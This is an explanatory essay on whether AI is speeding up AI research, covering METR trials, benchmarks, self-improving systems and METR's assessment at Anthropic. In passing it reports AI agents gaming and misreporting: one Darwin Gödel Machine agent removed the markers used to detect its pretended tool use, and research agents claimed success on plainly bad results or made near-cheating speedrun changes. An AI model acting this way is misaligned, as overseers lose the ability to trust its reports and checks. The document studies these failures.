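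These results have to be extrapolated a long way to apply to current models. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The experiments also left out reinforcement learning and everything else that labs have developed since 2023. Even so, the general pattern makes it hard to choose a value of *r* for an equation, because the measured rate of progress depends on which design is used as the baseline. For example, a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same efficient design seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no improvement when compared with ordinary Transformers, because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

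If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of what is counted as algorithmic progress came from growth in computing power and would stop when that growth stopped. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this is a serious flaw in the usual calculation, including the one behind their own figure of 6.5. In an extreme case they describe, a better algorithm helps only if the training run is large enough to use it. With a fixed supply of chips, any number of AI researchers could then keep inventing better algorithms without producing better models.

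But as Cunningham and colleagues point out, labs may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning to build large models. A lab with a fixed number of chips would look for different algorithms, as university researchers with small budgets already do. It might find many, since few well-funded labs have needed to look for them.

Outsiders usually treat any improvement that computing power can't explain as algorithmic progress, so they need to know how much computing power each model took. Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates of this computing power are uncertain for models released since 2024. If outsiders have increasingly overestimated it, they have underestimated algorithmic progress, and *r* may be higher than they think. Increasing underestimates could have the opposite effect.

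### When AI does most of the research

All of these estimates describe research that people did. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing to it before 2025. Applying the results to an automated lab assumes that AI researchers are interchangeable with human ones, only cheaper and more numerous. They could be worse if a thousand copies keep having the same idea, or better in ways that can't be seen in data on human hiring.

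In the period the historical data cover, labs also tripled their staff and their chips at about the same rate as their algorithms improved, so it is hard to predict what would happen if research labour grew a hundredfold and the chips didn't. Cunningham and colleagues calculate *r* by dividing one growth rate by another. This works while growth is steady, but they don't expect it to work if AI speeds up progress. That may already be happening, since METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

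Perhaps the most important missing number is how quickly AI takes over the tasks that only people can do now. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better AI gets more research work out of the same chips and shrinks the share of tasks that need a human. The speed of that shrinkage matters because the remaining human tasks delay all the others. Data from years when people did nearly everything contain almost no information about that speed. The model also leaves out the compute bottleneck, so it can't show whether chips would become the limit once people no longer were.

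The labs could measure some of this themselves. The best test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, but it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making it cheaper by using AI labour in place of people. An even cheaper option would be for a lab to ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If they thought twice the researchers would barely help without more computing power, the loop would probably be weaker than the 9% figure implies.

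## Controlled tests of AI doing AI research

Research managers might give the wrong answer, because people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. METR showed this in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers brought 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, from large projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

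The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. Before they started, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The slowdown was measured with models that are now long out of date, and the developers knew their own code so well that an assistant probably had little to offer. Their misjudgment of their own speed matters more. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they were working at about 0.84 times their usual speed, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If the Anthropic engineers who reported a fourfold uplift overestimated by the same factor, the true figure would be about 2.7.

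### Losing the control group

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained why they don't trust its results. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. These developers probably gain the most from AI, so the trial would understate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. It is also hard to tell how long each task took when a developer runs several agents at once.

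The raw results are weak evidence, but they had shifted towards a speed-up. With AI, developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks and new recruits took 4% less, though neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

A pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the recruitment problem by giving every participant an AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

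This is close to the measurement that Cunningham and colleagues were missing, which is how much more research a lab gets done when it switches to a better model. It doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a 1.8-fold gain would be enough to sustain the loop if the two models were less than about four ECI points apart and the gain held for research as a whole. This test covered only one small task with a single number to improve.

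### The same job for people and machines

Another way to test AI is to give people and agents the same research problem and compare their results. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, is a good example. It has seven tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster on GPUs (the chips that run most AI) or using small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one. Each task comes with some GPUs, a working but mediocre solution and a program that scores new solutions. The mediocre solution scores 0, and a strong solution by the task's designer scores 1. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts.

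With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the people. At eight hours the people were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents.

In July 2026, METR (2026) introduced a measure of this crossover called the "expenditure horizon". It is the budget above which people would make more progress than an agent, and below which they would make less. The budget includes wages, the cost of running the agent and the cost of its experiments.

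METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate how much human labour this progress took, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contestants and had an AI model estimate the hours behind each entry. The estimate was roughly 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

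Surprisingly, the hours of work needed for a given improvement hardly changed while the training speed doubled. In the equations from economics, this would put β close to zero, meaning that ideas were not getting harder to find, and *r* far above 1. METR doubts that this pattern would hold over a wider range, and the hours are partly guesswork. One contestant also mentioned about 500 hours of thinking and chatting over the year that don't belong to any particular entry.

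Six AI models then worked on the contest by themselves, each with 32 GPUs and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains turned out to be noise when METR reran their solutions. The two best models made real gains. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, which is about as much as one or two human entries. At METR's rate, a 1.5% speedup from human entrants would have cost about $3,750.

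The horizons depend heavily on what human progress costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes were close to cheating, such as stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target score. The maintainer liked a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying how long each step took, but called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs" and said they would be less useful for other models.

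These results are disappointing for anyone who expected agents to take over this kind of work by mid-2026. They may be slightly too pessimistic, because the starting code already contained some improvements by AI, which left fewer for the agents to find. The agents also wasted money. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, although METR doesn't think a thriftier set-up would have produced much larger gains. People working with agents might do better than either alone, but METR did not test this. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* lists Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 as newer models that the study left out.

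### Why the tests wear out

Once models pass nearly all of a test, it shows only that their ability lies somewhere above the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the latest models still failed relatively few tasks in the suite. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a range from under three hours to over twelve.

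Harder tasks are expensive to make. To establish that a task takes a month, someone has to pay a skilled person to work on it for a month. At $150 an hour, one attempt costs about $24,000, and it may fail. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

Outsiders who have reanalysed the data trust the trend more than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that plausible errors in the human completion times shift the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction but change the doubling time by less than 10%. This is reassuring about METR's timing of the tasks, but not about its choice of them. When METR changed the selection in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

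Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Above thirty minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Increasing the length of task a model can complete from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

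Another disadvantage of public problems is that models are trained on text about them. When METR started some agents from an old speedrun record, it found that later solutions had been in their training data. Starting from a recent record avoids this, but other agents have already worked on that code. METR wants a starting point that is neither too old nor too new, but one may not exist as AI contributes more.

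On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues responded with METR's latest set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at judgement than at coding.

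### Programs that improve programs

Neither kind of test has a loop in it, because nothing the AI finds makes the AI better. Two systems from 2025 came closer.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a scoring function. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some earlier programs from a database, favouring good ones.
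2. It shows them to Gemini, Google's language model, and asks for a change.
3. It runs the new program and scores it.
4. It puts the promising programs back in the database for the next round.

Only the programs change. Gemini stays the same throughout, and so do the scoring function and the search procedure.

Novikov and colleagues reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. It also made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the whole training by about 1%. The overall gain was much smaller because the calculation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, an example of Amdahl's law. This is a case of an AI helping to train its successor, but the effect was small and slow. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said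 the feedback loop takes months.

The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies itself more directly. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. That program would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are too difficult in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests.

The system starts with a simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and software that lets it read and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive and shows a language model the record of a task the agent failed. The model suggests an improvement to the agent's software. The agent edits its own code to make that change, and the system tests the result on real programming problems. The system archives any new agent that can still edit code, even if it is worse than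 its parent, because a later improvement may depend on it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were sensible but ordinary, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or producing several solutions and choosing the best. When Zhang and colleagues let only the original agent make the changes, the gains tapered off sooner, which suggests that self-improvement contributed to the gains.

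Still, the language model never changed, and neither did the rules for choosing and testing agents. The system was mostly learning to use the same model better, and the gains from that must end at some point. Eighty rounds, which took about two weeks and cost some $22,000, are too few to show when. One agent also cheated when given the task of no longer pretending to have used tools. It removed the markers that the researchers used to detect the pretence.

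Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe two strong successors from early 2026. One, TTT-Discover, changes the language model itself by training it further while it works on a single problem. It made a GPU routine used in the protein-folding program AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human version. The experts who had set the problem thought its strategy was similar to that of the best people, "but executed better". The extra training is only for that one problem, so it doesn't gradually make the model a better researcher in general.

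The other is autoresearch, a much simpler system by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for about five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the change if the model improves. In two days the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together. They cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. Karpathy did not consider this ground-breaking research, but he had failed to find the same improvements by hand.

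That gain is much larger than the 1.5% in METR's speedrun, even though it came from an earlier generation of models with far less equipment. This is probably because Karpathy's starting code had received far less competitive tuning than the speedrun's, which had already been through 78 records.

### Low apples and high apples

In their explanation, Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI agent to a robot picking apples in an orchard. The robot picks quickly but can reach only the low apples, while a person is slower but can reach them all. If each picks four apples, they have made equal progress, but the robot has picked a much larger share of the apples it can reach.

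In their simplest version, the share of apples still on the tree is

*h* × e^(−*pP* − *mM*) + (1 − *h*) × e^(−*pP*)

Here *h* is the share of apples the robot can reach, *P* and *M* are the amounts spent on people and machines, and *p* and *m* measure how fast each finds apples for the money. The first term covers the low apples, which both pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach.

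Suppose AI can find 30% of the possible improvements to an algorithm, and finds those ten times as fast as people do for the same money. A researcher working alone finds about a tenth of the remaining improvements each week. The table shows the total share found.

| Budget, in weeks of a researcher's pay | AI alone | People alone | AI first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 10% | 19% |
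| 2 | 26% | 18% | 27% |
| 5 | 30% | 39% | 46% |
| 10 | 30% | 63% | 67% |
| 20 | 30% | 86% | 88% |

AI alone is ahead for about three and a half weeks, then finds nothing more. In the last column, the lab spends 1.35 weeks' pay on AI, gets work that would have taken a person two and a half weeks, and then switches back to people. This saves a little over a week, whether the whole project takes five weeks or twenty.

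In the usual growth equations, by contrast, better AI permanently speeds up research. This is because they describe the state of technology with a single number, *A*, so a shallow improvement counts as much as a deep one of the same size. Cunningham and Shetty count the low and high apples separately, so each new AI model produces a jump followed by a return to the human pace. Since companies release new models every few months, outsiders could easily mistake the jumps for a smooth speed-up.

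They estimate that, as of March 2026, an agent's contribution to a well-studied problem was equivalent to about a week of professional work in one place and around a month in another. Running the agent twice wouldn't give a lab twice as much, because the first run would already have found the easy improvements. METR's later figure for Opus 4.8 on the speedrun was smaller, at $3,300, which is equivalent to 22 hours of work at METR's wage.

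Self-sustaining acceleration is possible under this model. Each round of improvements could help build a more capable AI, which could then find improvements that were previously out of reach. In terms of METR's measure, the loop sustains itself if each doubling of the time horizon lets AI find enough improvements to more than double it again in the next generation. That depends on how many improvements are just beyond AI's current ability, which nobody can count in advance.

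Progress in mathematics is a reason not to assume that few problems are within AI's reach. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who compared AI tools to machines that jump over the lowest walls in a mountain range. When he spoke, AI had helped to solve about fifty of Erdős's problems, and about six hundred remained. Tao thought that the next big advance in the models might bring "a few more" within reach. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, many of them hard.

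The model also leaves out many factors, including the time that agents save their users and the supply of chips for experiments. An agent's progress may also plateau because the software around it is bad or because it gives up early, rather than because the remaining improvements are harder to find. METR had to prompt its agents to continue because they often reported that they had finished before trying very hard.

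### Research without a scoreboard

In nearly all of these tests, agents worked toward a goal somebody else had chosen, and a program could score each attempt quickly. Agents have done much worse when they had to decide what was worth trying.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI produce a machine-learning paper from start to finish. Six agents handled successive stages, from the idea to the writing. Three attempts failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the experiments. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by Agents4Science, a conference that required an AI as first author.

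Most of the failures came from how the agents conducted the research rather than from their coding. The agents fell back on habits from their training data, and when a planned method proved difficult they drifted towards an easier one. Over long projects they lost track of earlier decisions, and they claimed success when the results were plainly bad. Trehan and Chopra also blame the agents' weak grasp of the field and poor judgment in designing experiments, which are harder to fix with better procedures.

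A stricter test had similar results with a newer model. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* article, reports that the Princeton computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and his colleagues took the research questions from two papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The questions were how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The team gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of computing power for each question, and asked the original authors to mark the result.

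The system handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, wrote a decent literature review and caught some of its own fabrications. But the authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The system settled on a hypothesis too early, and when its method failed, it narrowed its claims until they meant very little rather than revisit the hypothesis. It also left much of its time and computing power unused. Some experts think better software around the model would fix part of this, and Kapoor's team is still improving theirs.

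InnovationEval, from the research institute Epoch AI, scores AI agents on their ability to invent. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, asked agents to come up with a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, the agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

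In its November tests, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers do as part of their job. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

None of these samples is large, and a lab could tolerate many failed projects if agents were cheap and the occasional success was valuable. But someone would have to pick out the successes, which the agents do badly. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an automated reviewer can't be trusted by itself. If people have to read every paper, their reading time limits how many agents are worth running.

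The experiments in all these studies were also small. METR points out that testing a new training method on a frontier model may cost millions of dollars, so an agent couldn't try 700 changes on one. Small experiments can still lead to important discoveries. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun invented Muon, a better rule for adjusting a model's numbers during training, and developers have since used it to train a model with a trillion of those numbers. But people found Muon, and the maintainer's remark about knobs suggests that most of what the agents found would not transfer as well to larger models.

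The largest gap concerns repetition, the fourth claim in Good's argument. None of these tests trained a new frontier model using an AI's discoveries, set that model to work on the next one, and measured whether the second gain was bigger than the first. A proper test would require a lab to train two lines of models for several generations, one with AI's help and one without. The lab would have to pay twice for its most expensive activity, and half of its researchers would have to agree to work without AI.

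## Observation inside AI companies

No lab has announced an experiment like that. But AI companies keep records of how fast their models improve, and in 2026 Anthropic let METR study its records.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, for a total equivalent to two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to try those models itself.

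METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The evidence that outsiders can see comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports METR's main estimate that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

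That interval is too narrow because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. The index also depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across benchmark tasks. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1, which means almost no change, to 2.9, which means a dramatic one, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

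Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Cunningham and Shetty's orchard would produce the same pattern. Adding the unreleased internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a lasting change look more likely than a one-off jump, though a year is a short time in which to tell the two apart.

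Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Economists have had to guess at nearly the same quantities when they estimate the strength of the loop.

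### What else could have doubled the pace

METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, the most obvious rival explanation, did not cause the acceleration.

Training runs use only part of a lab's computing power, though. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, looks at the part that runs experiments. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the lab has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them on. He borrows an equation from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

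software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

In this equation, tripling labour alone makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast, while tripling both labour and computing power makes it three times as fast. Anyone who ignored the extra computing power would credit the whole gain to AI. After accounting for it, Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below half.

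METR's own guess is about 80%. The gap depends partly on how one assigns credit. If a lab buys chips only to keep up with its AI researchers, one could reasonably credit AI with both the chips and the researchers' work. But anyone asking whether the loop could run by itself has to count the chips separately, because they came from outside it.

Another possibility is that Anthropic's models got better at benchmarks without improving as much at anything else. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for this but did not settle on either. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison misleading.

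The benchmarks also have an upper limit, which Anthropic's models are approaching on more and more of them. All of the tasks are well specified, so Salvaggio's warning that progress on checkable work may not carry over to other abilities applies here. METR itself is unsure how the index relates to what the models can do in the real world.

The baseline may also be misleading, because Anthropic had a rather slow stretch before late 2025 and an ordinary pace afterward would look fast by comparison.

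One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Another said that, because of AI, people now try far more of the experiments they used to skip when each idea took a day or two to implement. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration AI had caused.

The 80% figure is therefore a judgement by people who saw a good deal of evidence, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. It applies to October 2026, but METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast.

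### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic has published its own figures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share of its code that Claude writes rose from a few per cent in early 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. ("Merging" code means adding it to the company's shared codebase.)

Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code, not their quality. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa tried to work out what the figure does imply. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, then under Cobb-Douglas, a common economic model, eight times as much code would raise their output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

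The opposite extreme is a model in which every piece of research needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Even if coding took no time, a researcher could only move the freed half of the week to the other work, so output and the amount of useful code would at most double. An eightfold rise in code fits this model only if most of the extra code is unnecessary. Kwa assumes that the code is as good as before and concludes that the true uplift is above 2. He adds that others at METR disagree.

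I think the unnecessary code deserves more weight than he gives it.

A commenter on the forum version of the note described a team that tests more product ideas than it used to but finds good ones about as often. Redwood Research had earlier guessed that engineers would get less than twice as much done even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it so easy to produce very low-value code.

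Some of Anthropic's other measurements are closer to research. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These gains are much larger than the 1.5% that Claude Opus 4.8 achieved on the NanoGPT speedrun, which suggests that Anthropic's starting code had a lot of room for improvement.

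In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and were scored on the share of a performance gap they closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

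Anthropic also tried to measure judgement, the ability that agents have most often lacked in outside tests. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn in a real research session. It gave various models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's choice or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

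Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so those percentages do not mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models were tested on the same moments, although a judge from the same family of models may favour the same kinds of choices.

OpenAI's best-known figure is the 100-fold rise, over six months, in the share of its research compute that goes to coding agents. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. The increase shows that OpenAI found the agents worth the compute, but it is only weak evidence of how much research they produce.

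People at AI companies still choose the problems and judge the results, so none of these figures shows a machine improving itself unaided. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers mentioned "signs of life".

### Four times as productive?

The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported is the median estimate from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, who compared their output using Mythos Preview with their output using no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. By October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls put the average at about twelvefold. METR treated that answer as very loose evidence.

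Greenblatt worked out the consequences of the fourfold figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The figure could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. It could also mean that AI helps as much as if everyone at the company did everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. He tested the second claim, which is far stronger.

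By his equation, a fourfold speed-up of labour makes algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which the extra labour doesn't affect. Overall progress would therefore be about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling its original pace would require a labour speed-up of about 5.3 times.

The answer depends a good deal on the exponent for labour. Greenblatt prefers 0.55 but finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies his method to several estimates of uplift.

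| Uplift in labour | Overall progress if the exponent is 0.3 | If it is 0.55 | If it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 (top of the range in METR's survey) | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 (Anthropic's March poll) | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 (Anthropic's October polls) | 1.7 times | 2.9 times | 4.1 times |

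Greenblatt thought a true fourfold uplift was very unlikely, and said that if he came to believe in it, he would expect full automation of AI research much sooner. He also objected to Anthropic's claim that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. That would be about a 40-fold uplift, while in his own model a 5.3-fold uplift is enough.

One good reason to distrust the polls is that people tend to confuse how much AI speeds up their work with how much value it adds. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both. The median answers were that tasks would have taken 3 times as long without AI, but that the work had become only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question.

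The two can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week. This counts as a large gain in speed, but the researcher would not have built the dashboard without AI.

METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see the finished work of only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial in which developers had misjudged their speed. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, which also weakens the survey.

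Anthropic's earlier surveys were worse. METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence.

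However, the sceptics may have overcorrected. An uplift of 1.55 would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central estimate is well above that range. If AI alone makes progress 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, Greenblatt's preferred exponent implies an uplift of nearly 4. This makes large uplifts harder to dismiss as wishful thinking, though it doesn't show that the March poll was right, since that poll concerned an earlier model.

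### Why doubled progress may not sustain itself

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the uplift must be even larger by now. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from similar assumptions and finds that doubling overall progress takes an uplift of roughly 4 to 9. Because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, she estimates that after several months researchers would need an uplift of about 10 to maintain the new pace. She notes that this is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but agreement between a rough calculation and a count of emoji is not strong evidence for either figure.

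Her argument explains why a doubled pace is weaker evidence of self-sustaining acceleration than it may seem. In Cunningham and colleagues' round numbers, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both tripled each year, so *r* is 1. If algorithmic progress doubles its pace, efficiency rises ninefold a year instead of threefold. Research effort then has to rise ninefold a year to sustain that pace. More staff and chips still supply a factor of three, so AI has to supply another factor of three every year.

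If AI's contribution stopped growing, progress would gradually fall back to the old rate, even though everybody would still be working several times faster than without AI. The acceleration would be self-sustaining only if AI could supply the entire ninefold increase by itself, without the company adding staff or chips. METR observed Anthropic during a year when both were growing quickly, so its result does not establish whether AI could sustain the acceleration alone.

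The two cases would differ in how much each new model adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the requirement is about 15% per ECI point, against a rough past average of 9%. Anthropic may have the data for a better estimate of that average, but the relevant details are redacted. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding does not show what would happen with a fixed supply of chips, because nobody expects the supply to be fixed next year.

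Cotra takes the possibility of compounding very seriously. She argues that if better models keep raising the uplift, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that the uplift will keep growing faster than the research gets harder, which the published data can't establish.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

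In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa describes the private version's central estimate as just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the early-warning threshold.

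In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. An expectation is enough under the policy, but the statement is partly a forecast, so it should not count as a second measurement alongside METR's.

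Anthropic also had money at stake. A company selling shares gains if investors believe its models are helping it pull ahead, and both Anthropic and OpenAI sell the coding agents whose usefulness they report. But the companies also have a reason not to exaggerate, since news of rapid acceleration makes regulation more likely, and Anthropic's public statement in August was more cautious than its private one. Still, readers have reason to prefer METR's estimate to Anthropic's.

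METR is more independent, though not completely. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. It acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

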